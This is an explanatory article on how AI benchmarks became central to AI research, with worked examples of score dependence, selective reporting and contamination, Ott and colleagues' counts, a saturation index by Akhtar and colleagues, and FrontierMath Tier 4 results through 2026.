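# The growth of AI benchmarks and evaluation as a scientific method in AI research

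## What an AI benchmark is and how research came to depend on it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One benchmark tests whether a system can name the main object in each of many thousands of photographs. Others test whether it can solve competition mathematics problems or fix bugs in real software. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new system, and researchers publish them to show that a new method works. Many of the numbers people quote about the speed of AI progress come from benchmarks.

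An evaluation is any procedure for drawing a conclusion about a system from its behaviour under test, and running a benchmark is one kind. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2016) lists two others in *AI Evaluation*: people can judge a system by observing or questioning it, as in the Turing test, and systems can play matches against each other, as chess programs do, and be rated on the results. Benchmarks became the most influential kind in research, largely because they are easy to repeat and give the same score no matter who runs them.

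### A worked example

Suppose an arithmetic test has 100 questions, called items. Eighty are easy (add two two-digit numbers) and twenty are hard (multiply two four-digit numbers). The scoring rule gives one point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise. System A gets all of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones right, for a score of 80 + 6 = 86. System B gets 90% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones right, for a score of 72 + 12 = 84. A leaderboard, which is a public list of systems sorted by score, would put A first.

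The author of the test then decides that it is too easy, takes out thirty of the additions and puts in thirty more multiplications. If each system keeps its old rate of success on each kind of item, the results look like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy items | 100% | 90% |
| Success on hard items | 30% | 60% |
| Score on the first version (80 easy, 20 hard) | 86 | 84 |
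| Score on the second version (50 easy, 50 hard) | 65 | 75 |

Neither system has changed, but System A's score has fallen 21 points, from 86% to 65%, System B's has fallen 9, and B now leads. A score depends on both the system and the items it is tested on, so the claim that "A scores 86% at arithmetic" is incomplete without a description of the items.

Hernández-Orallo's notation makes this explicit. He writes the average score of a system as

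$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Here π is the system, M is the set of items, and R(π, μ) is the system's result on a single item μ. 𝔼 is the average over repeated attempts, which matters because many AI systems don't always give the same answer to the same question. The weight p(μ) sets how much each item counts; in the arithmetic test, every item has a weight of 1/100. Changing M or p can change Φ even when the system stays the same. Hernández-Orallo also gives an alternative to averaging, which is to take the worst result on any item in M. A cautious user might prefer this rule, under which a single item that the system always gets wrong reduces its score to zero.

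Some of the difference between A and B on the first version may also be due to chance. Two points on 100 items is a small lead, and a different draw of eighty additions and twenty multiplications could have reversed it. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, complain that leaderboards rarely report error bars, so readers cannot tell which differences in rank are meaningful.

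A score can also mislead if the system has already seen the answers. A program that only stores the answers to these 100 questions would score 100. To prevent this, researchers keep the test items away from the system while it learns. These items form a held-out test set, and a score on them is evidence of how the system will do on other items of the same kind. Contamination occurs when test items or close variants of them get into the training data anyway. Suppose System A's developer trains it on web text that includes worked answers to ten of the fourteen multiplications that A would have failed on the first version. A could now score 96 without being any better at multiplying.

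Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of a classical benchmark: a problem that states what the system has to predict, a standard dataset that its makers have split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a 1998 collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The system has to identify the digit in each image, and its score is the share of evaluation images it gets right. Researchers tested new techniques on MNIST for years. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and the field regards the benchmark as finished.

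### How testing became normal

The word "benchmark" came from the computer trade, where it meant running the same program on several machines to decide which one to buy. According to the short history in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), this was fairly common by 1976, and there were standard libraries of mock programs for the purpose. Benchmarks were used to organise research only later.

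AI researchers of the time mostly worked without benchmarks. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with senior figures in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. They remembered a small community, concentrated in a few US institutions and funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, without expecting quick results. Researchers presented their programs in toy demonstrations, and one interviewee summed up the standard of success as "Oh my God it does that?" These memories were recorded decades later and come from a single community, but they agree with what critics wrote at the time.

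The most damaging critic was John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. *Fred Jelinek*, the linguist Mark Liberman's 2010 obituary of the speech researcher, describes how Pierce stopped most American work on machine translation and speech recognition. In 1966 he chaired a committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter accusing the speech recognition field of living on glamour and deceit. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment", because researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything definite from them.

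Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, found a way to answer this. His group compared algorithms on the same training and test material, using a fixed metric that a computer could calculate. If one algorithm made fewer errors than another, the group had learned something, even if nobody understood speech any better. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA and used the same approach to compare rival research groups. (Liberman dates this to 1986; the abstract of a 2011 conference talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science gives 1987.) Liberman calls this the "common task method", and many later writers call it the "common task framework".

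A sponsor defines a task precisely and publishes training data for it. Any group can compete by building a system from that data. A referee keeps a separate set of test items hidden from the competitors, runs each system on them or collects its answers, and computes the score by a rule that everyone knew beforehand. DARPA's referee was often the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For GALE, a DARPA translation programme, NIST's *Past projects* describes yearly evaluations that measured how many edits a system's output needed to become fluent and accurate.

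The motive was defensive at first. The AAAS abstract describes the method as an attempt to guard against fraud, and Liberman thinks DARPA mainly wanted to convince sceptics that the new programme would not repeat the old one. Church and Hestness go further and say that no other kind of programme in the area could have got American funding at the time. Many researchers disliked the constant testing, which they said made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten.

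Researchers came to accept the method because it helped with the research itself. A small group with no data of its own could enter a competition, because the sponsor supplied the data and a clear goal. Different laboratories could compare results without having to trust each other. Researchers could also test far more often. *More than Marketing?* (2024), which follows a history by Kenneth Church, stresses that quick automatic scoring let them try a change, keep it if the score rose, and try again. The slow fall in error rates also let DARPA show that its funding was producing progress in the years before there was any product. Liberman credits the accumulation of these small improvements, none a major breakthrough, with making speech recognition and machine translation usable by 2010.

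Evaluation became more common in AI papers over time, but the timing varied by field. Hernández-Orallo cites a count showing that more than 60% of papers at ICAIL, a conference on AI and law, contained no evaluation in 1987, compared with 20% in 2011. These figures come from one conference in a small specialty, so they do not generalize to AI as a whole. Church and Hestness report a faster change in computational linguistics, where evaluation sections were unusual in the early 1990s and standard a decade later, though this is a practitioner's recollection rather than a count. Information retrieval, the study of search, had shared tasks from the 1960s, while the main machine learning conference, now known as NeurIPS, stayed mostly theoretical until much later.

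*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how David Aha, a graduate student, set up a public repository of machine learning datasets at the University of California, Irvine, at about the time that DARPA's speech programme produced TIMIT, a widely used set of recordings. Using datasets as benchmarks then became the core of applied machine learning for decades. The best-known case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a yearly competition. A neural network won the 2012 competition by a wide margin, which did much to convert computer vision to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Language research followed with GLUE in 2018, which averaged scores on several tests of language understanding, and with a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019.

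Under the common task method, all competitors trained their systems on the same data, so a higher score was fair evidence of a better algorithm. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is instead trained on a vast body of text that its developer has gathered, mostly from the web, and is then tested on dozens of different tasks. The test items and the scoring rule remain, but competitors no longer share training data, and there is often no independent referee because developers commonly run the tests on their own models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that evaluators neither know nor control what a model was trained on, and that a model trained on more material resembling the test can outrank a better one.

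### Steering research and informing decisions

One of the two uses of benchmarks today is to steer research. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a field in which researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. This practice has brought successes both within and outside computer science. For example, John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a 2024 Nobel Prize for protein-structure models that had succeeded in CASP, a prediction challenge that began in 1994.

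Relying on benchmarks also has drawbacks. Church and Hestness think the field is better off with evaluation than without it, but they worry that publication has come to depend on numbers, with little interest in why a method works. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that the narrowness of benchmarks pushes a whole field towards one approach. Several families of methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to tests that favour deep learning, whose scores rise dependably with more data and computing power. The history fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that deep learning displaced the other methods because it worked better on problems people wanted solved. Leaderboards alone cannot settle which explanation is right, because the dispute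 is partly about whether they rewarded the right things.

The other use is to inform decisions outside research. Companies have to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions, and governments have to decide which systems need regulation. Both want evidence of what a system can do, and benchmark scores are the most readily available. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that benchmarking now informs policy, and that people use benchmarks to justify claims the designers never meant them to support. The first benchmarks had a similar practical use, since they served buyers.

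Church and Hestness recount how SPEC, a consortium founded in 1988, tried to help buyers choose between many makes of computer. Each vendor reported its computer's average speed-up over a reference machine across a broad collection of programs, and could also report the result for each program, so that buyers could look at the kind of software they ran. Church and Hestness also describe a large gap, which they name after their colleague Jack Godfrey, between how well language systems did in academic competitions and how well they did on the tasks of the government and industry sponsors who had paid for the work.

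The arithmetic test shows why such a gap can open even when nobody cheats. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training technique has improved System A can run the same 100 items before and after. The mix of easy and hard items hardly matters, as long as it stays the same and leaves room for improvement. But an accountant who wants A to do a year's calculations needs to know how well it will do on those particular calculations. If most of them are multiplications, the system ranked highest on the first leaderboard is the wrong choice.

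Developers who repeatedly test against the same public items will keep whatever raises the score, including changes that help only on those items. A benchmark used to guide research should be public, cheap and quick to run, so that many groups can use it. Someone deciding whether to release a system would rather have items that no developer has practised on and that resemble the situations in which the system could do good or harm, and would accept a slower and more expensive test to get them. These needs conflict, and it is an open question whether one benchmark can meet both.

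## How many benchmarks there are and which are used

Researchers have made thousands of benchmarks, so no single one has had to meet all of these needs. Most have had few users. Nobody keeps a complete list, so any count depends on which sources people search.

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) compiled 3,765 benchmarks, 2,447 in computer vision and 1,318 in natural language processing, covering 947 tasks. Their data came from Papers With Code, a public website where researchers recorded benchmark results. Much of the work was cleaning the data, which included sorting the tasks into a hierarchy and determining whether a higher number was better for each metric, since contributors had entered 87 of the metrics both ways. The data stop before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures are a baseline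 for what came later.

Only 1,935 of these benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time. Even among these, use was very uneven. In language research, the most popular 10% of datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and in vision, the most popular 5% appeared in as many as the other 95%. Some benchmarks may look neglected only because Papers With Code is missing results. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that the website held about a third of all record-setting results, though this estimate rests on only 14 papers that reported a record.

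They also studied how the best score on a benchmark changes over time. To compare benchmarks with different metrics, they expressed each new record as a share of all the progress on that benchmark:

$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

R_i is the new record, R_{i−1} is the previous one, A is the first reported result and M is the last and best. Suppose the successive records on a benchmark are 60, 62, 63, 78 and 80. The total gain is 20 points, and the four steps make up 0.10, 0.05, 0.75 and 0.10 of it, so one system accounts for three-quarters of the progress.

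Jumps like this were common. Ott and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group 1,079 record curves from 654 benchmarks by shape, including every curve with at least five entries over at least a year. The largest group, with 460 curves, rose steadily. Another 378 curves came close to their highest value early and then barely moved. The remaining 241 stayed flat for a long time before rising suddenly, so extrapolating from one of them just before the rise would have forecast almost no progress.

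The 378 early plateaus are harder to interpret because "highest value" means the best score anyone had reported. A curve can flatten because systems have run out of room to improve, methods have stalled, or researchers have lost interest. The 654 benchmarks are also only the heavily used ones, fewer than a fifth of the total.

### Counts since 2022

NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), the track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. These counts include rejected papers, and a paper may introduce several benchmarks or none. The organisers accepted about a quarter of the 2024 submissions, or roughly 460. NeurIPS reports that 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. If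 the share was similar in 2024, the track accepted nearly 400 papers with new datasets that year.

AI research as a whole was also growing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, although one of the five did not meet in 2014. That growth alone would have produced more benchmarks, but benchmark papers also seem to have become a larger share of research. In the sample used in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), they made up 10% of papers in 2022 and 18% in 2025, though the 2025 data are incomplete.

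Even within a single specialty, researchers spread their testing thinly across many benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers 152 papers about large models for satellite images and similar data. These papers used 401 benchmarks, with an average of 2.6 evaluations on each. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. The pattern is similar in AI safety, where *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 benchmarks and puts only 7 in its "popular" tier. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from large developers.

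The pace may be slowing. Submissions to the NeurIPS track rose by 84% in 2024 but by only 10% in 2025, and the catalogue of safety benchmarks has fewer new entries for 2024 and 2025 than for 2023. Even if the field added benchmarks at a constant rate, the total would grow every year, because few ever formally close.

Test tasks were already abundant before today's chatbots. In *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017) described a wave of new platforms, software environments where researchers can build many different test tasks. OpenAI Gym offered tasks from simple control problems to Atari games. OpenAI Universe was meant to cover anything a person can do with a screen, keyboard and mouse, and already had 1,000 environments. Microsoft built a platform on Minecraft, DeepMind had a set of 3D mazes and games, and Facebook used StarCraft. Hernández-Orallo and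 colleagues welcomed the variety but warned that the platforms formed an unstructured collection, with no clear criteria for which tasks to include or how much each should count. They compared this to the early years of psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities, before researchers had organized the space of tests.

### Why people keep making new benchmarks

One reason is that when the top systems all score near the maximum on a benchmark, somebody makes a harder version. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the last stage in a benchmark's life. A new benchmark either catches on or falls out of use. If it catches on, researchers compete on it until they consider it solved or can make no more progress, and then its creators or others produce a successor. SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, got a second version this way. The original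 stays on the record, and some researchers keep trying to raise their scores on it by hundredths of a percentage point.

New kinds of system also need new tests. The 2016 platforms were built for agents that learn by trial and error, and such agents cannot be tested with a set of labelled photographs. In Ott and colleagues' records, image classification benchmarks came first, around 2013. Benchmarks for answering questions and summarising text multiplied between 2015 and 2018. By 2020 the new language benchmarks mostly tested inference and reasoning, probably because systems had become good enough for such tests to be worthwhile.

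Academic careers also encourage researchers to make new benchmarks. Nearly everyone who uses a popular benchmark cites it, and since 2021 benchmark makers have had a prestigious place to publish. Researchers who propose new methods, meanwhile, need benchmarks on which those methods beat earlier ones. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) examines abstracts from six major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and finds that between 20% and over 50% of accepted papers, depending on the conference, claim state-of-the-art performance, meaning the best result so far. So many papers can claim this only because there are so many benchmarks, and it is easiest to set a record on one that few others have tried.

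Making test items has also become cheaper. This began before language models. One platform in the 2017 survey could generate new arcade games from a set of rules, and Universe could turn any program into a test environment. A language model can now draft thousands of questions, with answers, for very little money. By contrast, the research organisation Epoch AI hired expert mathematicians to write difficult problems for its FrontierMath benchmark. It is hard to say how much of the recent growth comes from generated items.

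Demand for benchmarks also comes from outside research. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) read the European Union's AI Act as requiring developers to benchmark the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. They also cite Bordes and colleagues, who list four uses for evaluation: engineers look for errors, buyers choose between models, operators and regulators judge whether a system is ready to deploy, and researchers study what models can do in general. These different uses give each group a reason to want its own benchmark.

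### Reporting the benchmarks that a system wins

The first problem is that results are no longer comparable. Of the geospatial papers, 35% report no results on any of the ten most-used benchmarks. If one group tests its model on five datasets and another group uses five others, readers cannot tell which model is better or which method to build on.

The second cost is that developers can choose what to show. Suppose three systems take four benchmarks and get these scores:

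| | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 71 | 66 | 80 | 44 | 65.25 |
| System Y | 70 | 54 | 86 | 50 | 65.00 |
| System Z | 72 | 60 | 74 | 56 | 65.50 |

Over all four, there is almost nothing between them. But a developer who reports only two benchmarks has six pairs to choose from:

| Pair reported | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
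| Mathematics and coding | 68.5 | 62 | 66 | X |
| Coding and reading | 73 | 70 | 67 | X |
| Mathematics and reading | 75.5 | 78 | 73 | Y |
| Reading and translation | 62 | 68 | 65 | Y |
| Mathematics and translation | 57.5 | 60 | 64 | Z |
| Coding and translation | 55 | 52 | 58 | Z |

Each system leads on two pairs. System Y comes last overall, but its developer can publish only the reading and translation scores and accurately claim a three-point lead. The number of possible selections grows quickly with the number of benchmarks. There are 15,504 ways to choose five benchmarks from twenty.

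Dehghani and colleagues tested how far this happens with real systems, using the scores of 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE. They recalculated the ranking for every selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners. For the top three or the top five places, almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another. Dehghani and colleagues use the term "benchmark lottery" to describe how a method's apparent superiority depends partly on which tasks the community happened to adopt.

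Still, 49 of the 55 models never came first, no matter which four tasks were used to rank them. Many of the 55 were also variants of one neural network design, and changing the tasks reorders models with similar scores more easily than models with widely different scores. The result therefore gives more reason to doubt small leads than large ones.

Dehghani and colleagues found a similar pattern outside language, in a suite of 19 vision tasks. *SELECTOR* (2022) reports that in numerical optimisation, where algorithms search for the inputs that give the best value of a function, the winning algorithm on one standard suite is often not the winner on another. Researchers can therefore pick the suite that favours their own algorithm. Dehghani and colleagues think the danger is greatest in fields such as recommender systems, which have no agreed set of benchmarks, so authors choose their own.

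One response is to look for a small set of tests that preserves the ranking from a much larger pool. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) treats this as an algorithmic problem. Using the chosen set would stop authors from picking favourable subsets, if they all agreed to use it, but the set would still reproduce any imbalance in the larger pool.

A developer can also keep the benchmarks fixed and choose among systems. If X, Y and Z were three versions of one product, the developer could report the best version's score on each benchmark: 72, 66, 86 and 56. These scores average 70, although no single version averages more than 65.5. Something like this seems to have happened with Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025. Branford and Kraft quote an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different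 models for different benchmarks.

### Who makes the benchmarks that others use

If the choice of tests can decide which system ranks first, it matters who makes the tests that researchers are expected to report. Koch and colleagues, as summarised by Ott and colleagues, found that a few high-profile organisations had introduced a large share of the widely used datasets, and that this concentration had increased over time. Language research was an exception, with more new datasets made for particular tasks.

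Ott and colleagues' data are consistent with this. They compared 20 heavily used datasets from 2018 with 20 that hardly anyone had used. Ten of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a top university or a leading AI company, compared with four of the unpopular ones. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it can't separate prestige from quality, because well-funded groups may make better datasets. Popular datasets were also more likely to have a public leaderboard and to cover several kinds of task, both of which any group can copy. Companies did not dominate at that time. Of the 40 datasets, 33 had a first or last author at a university or public institution, and 11 had one in industry.

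Branford and Kraft argue that power has since moved towards industry. They say a high score brings a developer praise, downloads, citations and public trust. As competitive systems become more expensive to build, fewer groups can win these rewards, and the winners gain more influence over what the field measures next. Branford and Kraft use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of oppression to analyse the effects. They describe researchers whose shared improvements mainly benefit companies that can turn them into products, and groups that lack computing power or work on languages that popular tests leave out. They also describe skilled people who must compete under rules they cannot change, and a mostly Western standard that is treated as neutral. For the last point, they draw on an earlier study by Kraft, Simon and Schimmler of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which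 had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places.

FrontierMath is their clearest case of a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for the benchmark to be created, then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI and the benchmark's developer had agreed not to reveal their partnership until then, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This account does not establish that OpenAI broke the promise. But outsiders who read the score did not know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, so they could not discount the score accordingly.

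Branford and Kraft accept that they cannot prove widespread misconduct, and say the harm comes mostly from choices that are each defensible. Their evidence that concentration exists is stronger than their evidence that benchmarks cause it. Training a leading model would be expensive with or without leaderboards, and the common task method originally helped small groups compete. They answer the related objection that anyone is free to publish a benchmark by pointing out that very few benchmarks become standards, which the usage counts support.

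### The case for having many

Having many benchmarks is still useful, and some areas have too few. Ott and colleagues describe a study in which they compared the tasks that clinicians most wanted AI to take over with the available clinical datasets. They found no benchmarks for some of the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation and administrative work. Most popular language model benchmarks test only English. If researchers cut the number of benchmarks, they would probably keep the famous ones, and these gaps would widen.

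Variety also protects against over-fitting, where improvement on one test does not carry over to other problems, because it is much harder to tune a system to two hundred tests at once than to one. Ott and colleagues therefore recommend multi-part benchmarks that cover different kinds of task, and mention BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 parts, as an extreme example. They also expect such benchmarks to last longer, because a specialised system cannot exhaust them. But they see a case for fewer benchmarks of higher quality too, because so many go unused. The two recommendations are compatible if the variety is within a shared collection and every developer has to report results on every part.

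Dehghani and colleagues object that simply averaging the scores from the parts favours all-round systems over one that is excellent at a single task. Ott and colleagues advise reporting the separate results where possible, as SPEC let computer vendors do. A buyer who needs a system for reading could then see that Y, which comes last on average in the table above, is the best choice.

NeurIPS renamed one of its tracks "Evaluations & Datasets" for 2026 and invited papers that analyse, reproduce or criticise existing tests. It still welcomes new benchmarks "when scientifically justified".

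## When a benchmark stops telling systems apart

When the best systems all get nearly the same score on a benchmark, they may have learned the task, the test may be too small to detect the differences between them, or some items may be impossible to answer correctly. The leaderboard looks much the same in each case.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are so close together that chance could explain the differences, and are also near the highest possible score. If the scores are that close together but not near the maximum, the researchers call the benchmark stagnated.

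Suppose the five best systems on a 500-item test all score between 41% and 42%. The test cannot rank them, but much higher scores are still possible, and a new kind of system could spread the scores out again. If the five scores lay between 98% and 99%, a better system could barely score higher. In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart, because nobody knows exactly how much noise the scores contain or how high a perfect system would score.

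Saturation is also different from human-level performance. If people average 70% on a test and the five best systems score between 75% and 95%, all five beat the human average, but the test still separates them. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because good human baselines are often missing or inconsistent.

If a benchmark is well made and its items cover the task, near-perfect scores mean that the task is solved. But a benchmark can also saturate when its items cover only part of the task. A test made only of the two-digit additions from the earlier arithmetic example would saturate as soon as the top systems could add, and it would not show whether they could multiply.

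### An index of saturation

To measure how far a benchmark has gone, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best system with the amount of noise in the scores. They start from the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a score s, written as a fraction, on a test of n items, it is roughly

$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}$$

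With α = 1, n_eff is the actual number of items and this is the textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, which treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had about 32. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the few very large ones to look unsaturated just because of their size.

The next step combines the errors of the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, and divides the gap between the scores by the result:

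$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}$$

R is the gap measured in standard errors. The saturation index turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the five systems are tied, R is 0 and S is 1. S falls to 0.37 when the gap is one standard error and to 0.02 when it is two. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, below 0.3 low, below 0.7 moderate, below 0.9 high, and one of 0.9 or above very high.

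On a test of 1,000 items, the best system might score 95% and the fifth 92%. With α = 0.5, n_eff is 31.6 and the standard error of the difference is 6.2 percentage points. The three-point gap is only 0.48 standard errors, and S is high, at 0.79. With α = 1, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, so the same gap is 2.7 standard errors and S is very low, at about 0.0006. The same scores can therefore make the benchmark look nearly useless or very good for ranking these systems, depending on α.

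The index swings this much because R² is proportional to n_eff. Moving α from 0.5 to 1 therefore multiplies R² by the square root of n, which raises S to that power. For a test of 1,000 items the power is 31.6, so even an index of 0.9 falls to 0.04. As a result, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category under both settings. Their order changes much less, because raising every index to the same power would preserve it, and it can change only where tests differ in size. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.92, where 1 would mean identical order.

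Akhtar and colleagues publish detailed figures for five benchmarks. They give the values for α = 0.5, and the same scores with α = 1 produce the last column:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
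| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.0001 (very low) |

All five change category without changing place. Akhtar and colleagues say that most changes are to an adjacent category, but three of these five fall by two or three categories.

The default setting seems to underestimate a test's ability to separate systems. By the usual 95% rule, which Akhtar and colleagues also state, two scores differ reliably when the gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. Under the default, the first and fifth systems on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, are only 1.23 standard errors apart, so the test could not reliably separate them. Yet Akhtar and colleagues reasonably describe it as still discriminating strongly. The textbook formula may overestimate a test's ability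 to separate systems, since it only covers chance in which items are on the test, and leaderboards also differ in how they prompt and grade systems. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't test the second condition in the definition, that the top system is at the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the ceiling instead of estimating how high a perfect system would score, so the top system always meets this condition. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its top systems score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves call stagnation.

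### Sixty benchmarks in 2026

Most of the 60 benchmarks in the study came from the 61 developer reports, which date from January 2022 to November 2025. A benchmark from these reports had to appear in at least five of them, be text-only, and have clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. The researchers then searched highly cited papers, and added scarce kinds of benchmarks, such as multilingual ones. Twenty-three annotators recorded each benchmark's properties, and the researchers compared these with the index.

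Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, including 14 at 0.9 or more. Nearly half can fairly be called saturated under the default setting, but that figure includes stagnated benchmarks and would be much lower with α = 1.

Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because the index S falls as the number of items grows, even if the scores stay the same. If the best and fifth-best systems score 95% and 92%, S is 0.93 on a test of 100 items, 0.79 on 1,000 and 0.48 on 10,000. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that AI systems behave differently on large benchmarks than on small ones. Using larger test sets is still sound advice, because more items make it possible to detect smaller differences.

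Saturation also increases with age, according to the study's abstract. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that included all the properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise for a familiar test, but systems have also had longer to improve on older benchmarks. The data cannot separate these explanations, because the study observed each benchmark only once. The selection may also miss some short-lived benchmarks, since any that developers dropped before they had appeared in five reports would usually be excluded.

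The conclusion about private test sets is weaker because only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their items secret. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between these and the public benchmarks, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy. But four benchmarks are too few to rule out even a large benefit. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among the four would fall from two to one, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

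Several other apparent differences are weaker than they look because the benchmarks being compared also differ in age. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger. Benchmarks with known quality problems were more saturated, but they were nearly 21 months older. Tests that require a written answer were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and this comparison is more reliable than most because each group has about 30 benchmarks of similar age. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, though the two groups still differed in age overall.

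Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, which makes it harder to optimise for fixed items. Two of the five benchmarks in the table, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, already get new items, and both have high or very high indices. New items of the same difficulty can prevent memorisation, but they do not give better systems more room to score higher.

### How long recent benchmarks lasted

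Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the problems take a specialist hours or, at the upper end, days. Two weeks after the launch, Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.3% and that most leading models had solved none of the problems.

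Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the model scored 98%. That month, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated after about 14 months.

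| System | Problem set | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 98% | all but one |

These scores were not all measured under the same conditions. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for each problem, because models were increasingly running out. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of those seven, removing them would have raised its score from 38% to 44%. The changes to the problem set therefore account for some of the jump to Astra's 98%, but GPT-5.4 Pro would still need credit for another 22 problems to match it.

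OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If this access had inflated GPT-5.4 Pro's score, the model should have done better on the 28, but it solved 25% of them and 55% of the other 20. Because the groups are small, this difference is only weak evidence against cheating. Tier 4 also saturated even though most of its problems are private.

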